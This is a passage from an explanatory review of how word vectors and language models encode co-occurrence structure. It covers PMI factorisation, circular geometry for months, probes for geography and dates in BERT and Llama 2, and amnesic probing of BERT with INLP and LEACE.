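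Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that the common version of word2vec implicitly reproduces a table of PMI values. This version learns to distinguish real pairs of words from *k* times as many random pairs. A pair (i, j) appears among the real ones at rate Pᵢⱼ and among the random ones at rate kPᵢPⱼ, so the correct odds that it is real are Pᵢⱼ/(kPᵢPⱼ). The model's score for a pair is the dot product of two vectors, and training adjusts it towards the logarithm of these odds:

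score(i, j) = PMI(i, j) − log k

Every pair can have exactly this score if the vectors have enough dimensions, but with a few hundred dimensions for a vocabulary of thousands of words, they can only approximate the table of scores. Replacing a large table with dot products of shorter vectors is called factorisation.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use a close relative of PMI:

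M(i, j) = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

For *ski* and *December* this gives 1.2 instead of 1.39. In the best short word vectors for this table, each coordinate is one eigenvector of *M*, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. The main axes of a PCA picture of static vectors therefore correspond to the largest regular patterns in the co-occurrence table.

The link to PMI also holds exactly for a very simple masked model. Suppose every text has two words and the model predicts one word, *k*, from the other, *c*. The correct probability is Pₖ꜀/P꜀, and its logarithm is

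log P(k | c) = log Pₖ + PMI(k, c)

The bias that BERT adds to each score can represent log Pₖ, the log of the word's frequency. The dot product of the vectors then has to represent the PMI, so BERT factorises the same table as word2vec. Without the bias, the vectors would also have to represent log Pₖ.

This formula doesn't extend to a masked model that reads a whole passage. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same pairs of words, but BERT can distinguish them. *From Tokens to Lattices* (Xiong and Staab, 2025) describes the corresponding quantity for a masked model as the PMI between two words given the rest of the sentence, which a table of word pairs can't hold. Pair counts probably still influence BERT's vectors, though. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which language models learned the statistics of pairs before more complex patterns.

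### Why months form a circle

Pair counts can produce simple shapes if they follow a regular pattern. Karkada and colleagues consider words whose co-occurrence, after correcting for frequency, depends only on the distance between the things they name. For example, January and March appear together about as often as June and August, because both pairs are two months apart.

The four seasons make a small example. Give each season a co-occurrence of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons before and after it, and 0 with the opposite season. With the seasons in the order spring, summer, autumn, winter, the table has four eigenvectors:

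| Eigenvector | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The coordinates come from scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The first eigenvector gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so centring removes it. The last contributes nothing because its eigenvalue is zero. The middle two eigenvectors place spring at (0.71, 0), summer at (0, 0.71), autumn at (−0.71, 0) and winter at (0, −0.71). These points lie on a circle in the order of the year. The two eigenvalues are equal, so the circle isn't stretched into an ellipse.

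If the four items are consecutive years instead of seasons, the first no longer follows the last, so their co-occurrence is 0 instead of 0.5. The squared distance between two items is 2 minus twice their co-occurrence, so the distance between the first and last rises from 1 to 1.41, and the points no longer form a closed ring.

Karkada and colleagues proved the general result. For evenly spaced items on a ring, the principal components are pairs of sine and cosine waves that go around the ring once, twice, three times and so on. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with distance, the variance along the *n*th pair is proportional to

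2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²)

where σ is a measure of how slowly co-occurrence falls, with the full ring having a length of 2. If σ is 1, the second pair has about 27% of the variance of the first. A two-dimensional PCA picture therefore shows a circle, and adding further components reveals ripples. Items on a line also follow waves, which give an open curve in two dimensions, like the arch of the 100 invented years earlier.

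### Evidence from trained models

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on static vectors they computed from 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. As predicted, the months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve. The researchers left *May* out when choosing the axes because its use as a verb distorts its counts. The curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars because so many articles discuss those years that their co-occurrence no longer depends only on distance in time.

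The researchers found similar shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an autoregressive model, when they ran prompts such as "The month of the year is January" through it. When the context made clear that *May* was a month, the circle became more regular from layer to layer. The model's tokenizer splits years into digits, so years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, also had similar vectors. This similarity does not come from the order of the years.

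The circle does not depend on sentences that mention two months together. In another test, Karkada and colleagues replaced the count for every pair of months with the value expected by chance, which set those entries of the table to zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the full table of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products were close to the table's original values for pairs of months.

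The information came from other words. *Ski* appears more often with *December* than with *August*, and *beach* does the opposite. In the researchers' model, word *i* has a favourite time of year tᵢ, and its probability at time *t* is

P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where *g* is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. For example, let *g* be a cosine wave with a height of 0.8. If words occur independently of one another once the time of year is known, averaging over the year shows that two words with the same favourite time appear together 1.32 times as often as chance predicts. Words half a year apart do so only 0.68 times as often, and words three months apart match chance exactly. The PMI therefore depends only on the time between them.

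If the vocabulary contains many seasonal words, they all contribute to the same pair of large eigenvalues, and changing the 144 entries for pairs of months makes little difference. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle. The number words from *one* to *seventeen*, which have no season, did not restore it.

The proofs cover static vectors, and the main tests used Wikipedia vectors and Gemma-type models rather than BERT or RoBERTa. The theory also usually got the absolute size of the waves wrong, because real co-occurrence tables violate one of its simplifying assumptions, though it predicted their relative sizes well. The thin curve of years in BERT's vocabulary is what the theory would lead one to expect, but no one has removed the relevant counts from BERT's training text to check the cause. (The next section covers places, for which the same theory predicts patterns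 that vary slowly across a map.)

### Sets of interchangeable words

Months and years have a natural order, but most words do not. For these, Mickus starts from Harris's idea of substitution sets. *Monday*, *Tuesday* and the other days can all fill the gap in "On ___, the office is open from 9AM through 5PM", so they form a set. Once *Wednesday* and *Sunday* count as interchangeable, "The university is closed this Wednesday" and "The library is closed this Sunday" provide matching contexts for *university* and *library*, which can then form their own set. Repeating this step groups more words without definitions.

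A masked model's output is a graded version of such a set, with a probability for every word instead of a strict rule about membership. To test whether these sets make grammatical sense, Mickus trained small masked models on 20 million sentences from books and Wikipedia. One model had information about word positions, while the other saw the surrounding words as an unordered collection. A word2vec model served as a reference. For each gap, Mickus kept every word above a probability threshold, set so that about 80% of the sets would contain the original word. He then checked how many members could have the same part of speech as that word. Where there are two values, the first is for books and the second for Wikipedia:

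| Model | Original word ranked first | Members with a matching part of speech | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| With positions | 45.0% / 39.7% | 87.3% / 84.1% | 42 |
| Without positions | 28.9% / 19.3% | 76.9% / 72.0% | 285 |
| word2vec | 3.3% / 3.3% | 60.3% / 60.8% | 26,441 |
| Whole vocabulary | – | 47.1% / 47.4% | – |

The whole vocabulary scores 47% because many English words belong to several classes and the test accepts any overlap. Unordered context accounts for a large part of the improvement over this baseline, and word positions add another 10 to 12 percentage points. The size of the sets explains much of word2vec's low score. When Mickus kept only the ten most likely words from each model, word2vec scored about 72%, roughly the same as the masked model without positions.

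With positions, the sets also varied in size as a linguist would expect, averaging 51 possible words for verbs, 47 for nouns and 21 for articles. These results are about predictions rather than vectors, but the output vectors help produce the predictions, so words that often belong to the same sets should tend to have output vectors that are close together.

### Training on shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested the importance of word order more directly in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* by training masked models on sentences with shuffled words. After further training on specific language tasks, the models still did well on many of them. Shuffling destroys a sentence's grammar but keeps the same words together, so models can learn much of what such tasks require from co-occurrence.

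Mickus cites the same work as evidence that models need positional information for high performance. The two findings are compatible because a model trained on shuffled text still has position vectors, and it may learn to use them when it later trains on ordinary sentences. Good results after this further training therefore don't show that the original vectors contained word order, and a high score on a language task is weak evidence that the vectors represent sentence structure.

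### Concepts in the predictions

Substitution sets group words, but they don't explain how one category can contain another. Xiong and Staab use formal concept analysis, a method that builds a hierarchy of categories from a table of objects and their attributes. A formal concept is a set of objects together with all the attributes they share, provided that no other object has all of those attributes.

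Suppose eagles and owls fly and hunt, while penguins swim and hunt. The attributes "fly" and "hunt" define a concept that contains eagles and owls. "Hunt" alone defines a broader concept that contains all three birds. Concepts with more attributes contain fewer objects, and ordering them this way gives a structure called a lattice. "Birds that swim and hunt" is also a concept, although English has no common word for it.

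To get the table from BERT, Xiong and Staab wrote sentence patterns such as "The ___ is an animal that can ___". They filled one gap and recorded BERT's probabilities for the other, then combined the results of three patterns. For comparison, they tried to predict which objects had which attributes from the distances between the last-layer vectors of the objects and attributes.

For regions and their official languages, BERT-base's probabilities ranked the right answer first in up to 75.1% of cases, compared with 24.9% for vector distances. The resulting lattice included a group of regions where people speak both French and German, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. For animals, the right answer came first in only 7.8% of cases and was in the top ten in 49.3%. Ordinary BERT failed almost completely on diseases and their symptoms, while a version trained on biomedical text did much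 better.

BERT's predictions can therefore contain structure that plain distances between its vectors don't show. In Xiong and Staab's t-SNE picture, animals that fly are separate from those that don't, but each dot represents a row of probabilities rather than one of BERT's vectors. The picture also doesn't show that BERT stores a lattice, because their method would build a lattice from any table of objects and attributes.

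Their explanation of how the table gets into the model is also idealised. They assume that each training sentence combines a true pair of object and attribute with a neutral pattern, and prove that simple counting then recovers the table. But writers choose what to mention, so "penguins cannot fly" may be a more common sentence than "sparrows can fly", and a method that counts pairs of words would link *penguin* to *fly*.

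### When the structure appears

Some of this organisation appears early in training. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) compared distances between vocabulary vectors with human similarity ratings, parts of speech and other word classes. They did this for 153 versions of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B, saved at different stages of training. Both are autoregressive models with separate input and output tables.

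The match with SimLex-999 nearly reached its final level within the first 10,000 training steps (Pythia trained for more than 140,000). In Pythia, the match with grammatical classes peaked after about 15% of training, then fell slightly and levelled off. In OLMo, the match with parts of speech kept rising. The vectors continued to move long after this early period. The word pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

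Frequent words settled first. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups of 100 and compared the distances between words in each group during training with the final distances. The 100 most common words approached their final arrangement well before the next 100. They settled sooner because they occur so often in training, even though each occurrence changed a common word's vector less than a rare one's. Many of the most common words are also function words, so the study can't separate the effect of frequency from that of grammar. Words of similar frequency rank kept moving closer together throughout training, so a picture from late in training may show more organisation by frequency than an earlier one.

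Only the 100 most common words lost all trace of their random starting positions. The distances among less common words still correlated with their distances before training. Some of the layout of rare words in a picture of such a model is therefore left over from those random positions. This may be less true of BERT. In Lopardo and colleagues' measurements of OLMo-1B with separate input and output tables, the cosine between a token's starting vector and its vector after 20,000 steps averaged 0.87 in the input table but only 0.56 in the output table. BERT uses one table for both, so its vectors also receive the output adjustments and probably move further from where they started.

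By the end of training, Pythia's distances correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of similarity but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness. For GloVe, the figures were 0.59 and 0.50. Compared with FastText, BERT's lower layers also did better on similarity than on relatedness. The pressure to group words that fit the same gaps could explain both results.

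## Can colours, places and dates be read from the vectors?

Human ratings of word similarity are an imperfect standard for a language model, because the raters learned their words from much the same language as the model was trained on. Colours, places and dates can be checked against standards outside language, such as colour measurements, maps and calendars. In such tests, language models' vectors show a good deal of the right structure, but much of it is also present in static word vectors.

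### Two ways to score an arrangement

One method is a linear probe that turns the vector of a city's name into a latitude and a longitude. The usual score, computed on cities left out of the fitting, is the share of variance explained,

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a city's true latitude, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average latitude. Perfect predictions score 1, predicting the average for every city scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose three cities lie at 10°, 30° and 50°, and the probe predicts 20°, 30° and 40°. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average to 800, so R² is 0.75. The cities are in the right order, but on a map squeezed to half its height.

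The other method, representational similarity analysis, involves no fitting. Researchers make one table of the similarities between all pairs of words according to the vectors, and another according to the world. They then check whether the two tables rank the pairs in the same order. One score for this is Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / comparisons

Suppose red and orange are the most similar pair among three colours in both tables, but blue is closer to red in one table and closer to orange in the other. Two of the three comparisons between pairs agree and one does not, so τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

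A probe can rely on a few coordinates, and some of the structure it finds may come from the probe itself. A similarity table uses every coordinate, so it is closer to what a picture shows, though outlier dimensions can distort the similarities.

### Colour

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared colour words in BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA with CIELAB, a colour space with coordinates for lightness, red–green and blue–yellow. Distances in CIELAB correspond to the differences people see. The colours came from a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour chips. The researchers kept the 18 most common terms and placed each at the average position of the chips people had given that name.

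They got the word vectors by putting every term into the same 366 simple sentences, such as "i have a red skirt", and averaging the results. They also tried each term alone and in random sentences from the web. The baselines were static vectors from fastText and a list of each term's PMI with every other word.

The similarity tables convert a CIELAB distance *d* into a similarity of exp(−0.001 d²). A distance of 10 gives 0.90 and a distance of 50 gives 0.08, so all pairs of colours that are far apart have similarities near 0. The table below gives averages over all layers, with the best layer in brackets. For the linear map, the score is the share of variance explained minus the share explained after shuffling the chips' colours.

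| Vectors | Similarity tables (τ) | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, same sentences | 0.19 (0.24) | 0.75 (0.76) |
| ELECTRA-large, same sentences | 0.16 (0.23) | 0.76 (0.78) |
| BERT-large, term alone | 0.01 (0.16) | 0.73 (0.75) |
| fastText | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| PMI, within three words | 0.17 | 0.71 |

A τ of 0.24 means that the two tables agree on about 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The correlations were no longer significant when the researchers shuffled the colours, so the match is real but weak. Abdou and colleagues conclude that large language models encode the colour space markedly better than simple co-occurrence statistics do. The similarity tables don't support this for fastText, whose single score is above BERT's average and about equal to that of BERT's best layer. The comparison with the best layer favours BERT, because that layer was chosen from 24. When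 the terms were presented on their own, one layer of RoBERTa-large reached 0.33, although the average across layers was near zero.

The linear-map scores look much better, but most of their height probably comes from the survey. To get a vector for each chip, the researchers averaged the vectors of the terms people had used for it. If 60% of people called a chip blue and 40% called it purple, its vector is

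0.6 · (vector of *blue*) + 0.4 · (vector of *purple*)

With only 18 term vectors in 1,024 dimensions, a linear map can send each term to almost any point in CIELAB. It can send *blue* to the average blue and *purple* to the average purple, so the chip lands between them, close to its true colour. This would work for almost any 18 different vectors, even random ones. The similarities between BERT's vectors for terms on their own have almost nothing to do with colour, yet the linear map still scores 0.73, which fits this explanation. Shuffling the chips' colours can't reveal the problem, because it also breaks the link between the colours and their names. A better control would give each term a random vector or leave whole terms out of the fitting.

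The vectors for warm colours such as yellow, orange and red matched CIELAB better than those for blue and green. The researchers connect this with a 2017 study by Gibson and colleagues, which found that people communicate warm colours more efficiently than cool ones, perhaps because the objects people care about tend to be warm-coloured and backgrounds tend to be cool. The match comes mainly from broad groups of colours. In both BERT and CIELAB, *violet* is close to *purple*, *lavender* and *pink* and far from *olive* and *gray*, but the order within such groups isn't consistently the same in both.

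Colour terms fitted less well if they often occur in fixed phrases, such as *Red Army* and *Black Death*, and better if they describe many different nouns. How often a term appeared in plain statements like "The banana is yellow" made no significant difference. These findings are tentative because they rest on only 18 terms.

### Cities in masked models

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tested 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants. They put each name into three sentences, such as "She moved to X", and averaged the vectors from each model's last four layers. They then trained a linear probe and a small neural network on 80% of the cities and measured how far the predictions for the rest were from the true locations. These are the average errors in kilometres:

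| Vectors | Linear probe | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-base | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-base | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |
| Shuffled coordinates | about 6,900 | about 8,000 |

All the vectors contain some geographical information, and the larger masked models did better than the smaller ones. But even BERT-large was off by about 3,000 kilometres, which is accurate enough to identify a continent but not a country. Word2vec came second with the linear probe and first with the network.

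The ranking is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers hadn't tuned the network's settings, and the masked models did worse with it than with the linear probe, which suggests that the network overfitted their longer vectors. Word2vec was also trained on at least 100 billion words of news, while BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words. The results therefore show only that a static method can capture geography about as well as BERT, not that BERT's design is worse at it.

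A classifier given the vectors of two countries could tell whether they share a border with 84% accuracy for RoBERTa-large and 85% for word2vec. But the probes for RoBERTa-large misplaced cities by more than 3,600 kilometres on average, so a high score on a local relation such as a shared border is weak evidence that an accurate map can be read from the vectors.

Liétard and colleagues also found that cities in the same country had more similar vectors than cities in different countries. The average cosines were 0.77 within countries and 0.65 between them in BERT-large, 0.94 and 0.93 in RoBERTa-large, and 0.51 and 0.24 in word2vec. Anisotropy compresses the range of cosines, so the small gap in RoBERTa-large doesn't mean that the model separates countries less well.

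### Places and dates in Llama 2

Much stronger results came from Llama 2, a family of autoregressive models far larger than BERT. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of places, people and works through the models. They fitted linear probes to the vector at the last token of each name, at a layer 60% of the way through the network. These are the R² scores on held-out names for the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, and the largest, with 70 billion:

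| What the probe predicts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of 39,585 places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Coordinates of 29,997 US places | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Coordinates of 19,838 New York City places | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death years of 37,539 historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of *New York Times* headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

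The scores rose steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes scored hardly any higher than linear ones, so a linear map finds nearly all the information that they can. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that such models have "basic ingredients of a world model". They said earlier work with word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. They didn't test static vectors on their own data.

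### What static vectors already contain

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, showed that ordinary newspaper text contains enough information to draw a rough map. They used latent semantic analysis, an early method that starts from a table of which words occur in which paragraphs and reduces each word to 300 numbers. They drew a two-dimensional map from the cosines between the vectors for 50 large US cities, without fitting it to the cities' real coordinates.

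One axis of the map correlated with longitude and the other with latitude. The correlations were 0.61 and 0.32 for text from the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.29 and 0.40 for the *New York Times*, and 0.32 and 0.44 for the *Los Angeles Times*. The researchers then replaced the 300 numbers with counts of how often two cities appeared within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, which gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.32. The average positions that 28 students in Memphis marked on paper had correlations of 0.81 and 0.83 with the true positions.

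These figures aren't comparable with the scores for Llama 2 because they cover 50 cities in one country and the method had no correct answers to learn from. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that such a map also can't be used to tell north from south or east from west. A probe avoids this problem because it is trained on the true coordinates of cities.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, made the direct comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's own places and historical figures, with the same division into training and test items. The simplest baseline averages the static vectors of the words in a name. This can't tell apart two places with the same name, so Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives every Wikipedia article a static vector of its own. Training fits this vector to predict the words around links to the article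 and the other articles connected with it. All the rows in this table, including the one for the autoregressive model Pythia-2.8B, cover the same items:

| Vectors | R² latitude / longitude | Median error | R² death year | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| fastText, average of words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 3,038 km | 0.62 | 160 years |
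| Wikipedia2Vec, one per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Static vectors therefore account for half or more of the variance in places and dates. With one vector per article, they match Pythia on coordinates and come within 0.02 of Llama on death years, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison favours the article vectors in one respect, because someone has already identified which place or person each name refers to, whereas Llama is given only the name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, which supplied the list of places.

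The two kinds of score can diverge. Wikipedia2Vec and Pythia have almost the same R² for places, but Wikipedia2Vec's median error is twice as large. R² weights large errors heavily, so Pythia probably places most cities fairly well and a few on the wrong side of the world, while Wikipedia2Vec places most of them moderately far off.

Much of Llama's advantage comes from context. When Barenholtz averaged Llama's vocabulary vectors over all the tokens in a name, before any layer had changed them, R² was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude. A picture of Llama's vocabulary vectors would therefore contain about as much geography as a picture of static vectors.

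Barenholtz also looked for words whose GloVe vectors are closest to those of places in a particular compass direction. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as *learnt* and *organising*, western ones to the names of American universities, and southern ones to words such as *dengue*. Together these words narrow down a place's position, although none of them gives it directly. Seasonal words such as *ski* restored the circle of months in a similar way.

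Dates follow the same pattern. Karkada and colleagues could read the numerical year from static vectors with a linear probe, using only the main components of the vectors. Their theory relates the squared error ε² to the number of components *r*:

ε² ∝ r^(−1/D)

where D is 1 for years and 2 for places. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for years, but four times as many for places. The main components hold the broadest differences, so even a low-dimensional summary can separate distant centuries or opposite coasts, while fine detail takes many more dimensions.

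### Rarely mentioned places

Accuracy depends on how often people write about a place. For the *New York Times*, Louwerse and Zwaan's map had a combined correlation of 0.59 with the true positions of the seven most frequently mentioned cities, but 0.24 for the 33 least frequently mentioned. The groups are small, and for the *Los Angeles Times* the map was most accurate for the cities in the middle frequency group.

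Llama is larger, was trained on more text and uses context, but it also predicts latitude less accurately for poorly documented places. About a tenth of the places in Barenholtz's test had no vector in Wikipedia2Vec, which is a rough sign of obscurity. Llama's R² for latitude was 0.89 for places with such a vector and 0.70 for those without. GloVe's was lower for both groups, at 0.48 and 0.34.

The New York City list is the most extreme case. It contains many schools, churches and bridges that few texts mention, and even the largest Llama model reached an R² of only 0.36. Obscurity may not be the only reason for the low score, because identifying the right country doesn't help a probe locate places within one city.

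### A map or a list of countries?

Gurnee and Tegmark raised this problem themselves. Suppose a model's vectors contained only a separate direction for each country, with no information about where the countries are. A probe could learn during training to assign 47° north to the direction for France and 0° to the one for Kenya. It would then place every French town near the middle of France and produce a convincing world map, although all the geography would come from the probe.

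Such a list would be enough for a very high score. Barenholtz calculated that placing each location at the average position of its true country gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, above Llama's 0.88 on the same items. For historical figures, knowing only the century of death gives an R² of almost exactly 1.

Within countries, predicted latitude correlated with true latitude at 0.35 for Llama, 0.20 for Pythia and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with the average prediction for its country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the predicted differences within countries were mostly error. Within centuries, no set of vectors put people in a meaningful order.

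A single worldwide probe may miss local information because differences between countries dominate the variance. Barenholtz removed everything from Llama's vectors that was linearly predictable from a place's country and trained a new probe on the rest. Within countries, its predictions correlated with latitude at 0.55 and longitude at 0.53. These correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39 when he also removed what static vectors could predict. This is the best evidence that Llama's vectors contain geography beyond both country labels and the static baseline, though labels for states and provinces could explain some of the remaining correlation.

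In a stricter test, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out at a time. They then measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to a place's true location than its own prediction was. For the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16%, with 50% expected by chance. The probes tended to put the missing countries in the right direction relative to others, but in the wrong position. They considered this weak evidence for a real map, since the vectors could also contain labels for larger regions.

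When Barenholtz left whole continents out of training, every set of vectors did worse than predicting the average. Without the Americas, Llama's median error in longitude was about 153 degrees, not far from the opposite side of the world. This is a harsh test, because the probe had to predict longitudes far outside the range it was fitted to. A model could contain a good map of each continent and still fail if the continents didn't share one set of straight axes, so the failure is evidence against a single linear map of the world but doesn't rule out other kinds.

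For dates, Barenholtz left out one of five periods at a time. Llama scored 0.19, Pythia 0.11 and GloVe −0.11. The Wikipedia2Vec article vectors scored −0.27, although they had nearly matched Llama on the usual held-out test. Llama thus has an advantage that the usual test doesn't show, but its score is still low. For people who died between 1386 and 1599, Llama's median error was 108 years, and guessing the middle of that period for everyone would have given a smaller error.

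A blurred map would also order places poorly within countries, so poor order there doesn't settle the question either. In Karkada and colleagues' study, the main components of the vectors for 48 US states varied gradually across the country, both in static vectors and in a large language model. Their theory predicts this if co-occurrence depends on distance, without requiring a label for each state. A map made from these few components would show broad regions well but neighbouring towns badly.

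Cities near borders could help show whether the vectors contain a blurred map or only a list of countries. Malmö is in Sweden, but a bridge connects it to Copenhagen. If a probe relied only on country labels, it would place Malmö several hundred kilometres too far north, near the average of all Swedish places. If it relied on a blurred map, it would place Malmö about as close to its predicted position for Copenhagen as to its predicted positions for Swedish cities at a similar distance. The test would also need static vectors as a baseline. Liétard and colleagues point out that people often write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", and the phrase alone could bring the two names together.

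## Does the model use what the pictures show?

A probe or a picture can reveal information that has no effect on a model's predictions. In BERT's output step, each token's score depends on the dot product of that token's output vector and the final vector *h*. Suppose *h* is (2, 5, 1) where the text calls for a singular verb and (2, 5, −1) where it calls for a plural one. Suppose also that every output vector has a zero in the third place. A probe could tell the two cases apart perfectly, and a picture would show two groups, but each word's probability would be the same in both cases. Vectors in earlier layers can also hold information that no later layer uses.

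For this reason the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) calls probing "fundamentally correlational". A causal test changes the vector and measures what happens to the predictions. In an early example the review describes, researchers used a probe for singular and plural to adjust the internal state of an older type of network. The network then predicted the right verb form more often, so it must have been using that information.

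### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested whether BERT-base relies on six grammatical and semantic properties when it fills a gap. They erased one property at a time from the final vector.

1. Run sentences through BERT with a word hidden, and save the last layer's vector at the gap.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as the hidden word's part of speech, from that vector. The classifier's weights define directions in the space.
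3. Remove those directions by projection, the same operation that removes principal components. For example, removing the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the vector (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is at a right angle to that direction.
4. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does hardly better than always choosing the most common label.
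5. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's output step and count how often the top guess is the hidden word.
6. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions removed, because any damage to a vector can make predictions worse.

The repeated projection in steps 2 to 4 is called INLP. With nothing removed, BERT guessed the hidden word correctly in 57.0% of cases on the text used for the first three properties below, and in 57.7% on the different collection of text used for the others. The figures in brackets are the scores for always choosing the most common label.

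| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words guessed, random removal | Words guessed, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical relation | 71.2% (11.4%) | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 78.3% (13.2%) | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% (31.8%) | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Type of name, if any | 90.7% (86.1%) | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
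| Start of a phrase | 85.5% (59.3%) | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| End of a phrase | 83.2% (58.5%) | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The clearest positive result is for the 12 broad parts of speech. Removing 240 random directions lowered BERT's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, while removing the 240 directions linked to part of speech lowered it by almost 24. The first row is inconclusive because the procedure wiped out BERT-base's vectors, which have only 768 dimensions.

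Removing information about broad parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy most for function words. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for determiners such as *the* and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions such as *and*, but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example *and* with *rotate*. Of 12,700 gaps for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it filled 3,982 with a noun or verb, up from 200 before the removal. A picture that separates function words from content words therefore shows a difference that BERT relies on, even if part of the distance comes from word frequency.

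By contrast, removing information about phrase boundaries from the final vector lowered BERT's accuracy on hidden words by only about a point, although a probe could detect the boundaries about 25 points more accurately than the baseline. When the words were visible, removing this information raised BERT's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% or 94.3%.

### Does probe accuracy predict use?

Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy doesn't indicate how important a property is for the model's predictions. For visible words, the rank correlation between accuracy and importance across the six properties was close to zero (p = 0.87).

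That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems. Six properties are too few to reveal anything but a very strong relationship, and raw probe accuracy is a poor measure when some properties are much easier to guess than others. The probe for names scored 93.5% on visible words, but always answering "not a name" would have scored 86.1%. Subtracting such a baseline from each probe's score gives a rank correlation of 0.77, though this isn't statistically significant either. The drops in accuracy also rank in exactly the same order as the numbers of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues warn that these unequal numbers make it hard to say which property matters most. Phrase boundaries support their conclusion better than the correlation does, because one clear example is enough to show that a property can be easy to detect but hardly used.

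The effect of removing a property also depends on the layer. Removing phrase boundaries had the most effect in layers 5 to 7, so BERT may use them there and no longer rely on them by the last layer. Removing broad parts of speech had the most effect around layer 3 and in layer 12, although probes could detect them accurately at a masked position only in the upper layers. The layer where a picture shows the clearest groups is therefore not always the one where those groups matter most.

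### A more precise eraser

INLP removes so many directions that it also deletes unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the test on BERT with two methods that remove only one direction per class. Mean projection removes the direction between the average vector of a class, such as nouns, and the average vector of everything else. If nouns average (2, 1) and all other words average (−2, 1), it sets the first coordinate to zero, and both averages become (0, 1). LEACE, a related method, provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property.

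The table shows the percentage of hidden words that BERT guessed correctly after each kind of removal. The first number in each cell is for removing random directions, and the second is for removing the property's own directions. The unaltered model guessed 57.0% correctly.

| Method | Grammatical relation | 45 parts of speech | 12 parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, repeated | 9.2% / 17.0% | 4.7% / 13.9% | 54.3% / 33.3% |
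| Mean projection | 56.7% / 44.6% | 56.7% / 34.2% | 56.9% / 48.6% |
| LEACE | 56.5% / 48.2% | 56.6% / 37.6% | 56.7% / 50.4% |

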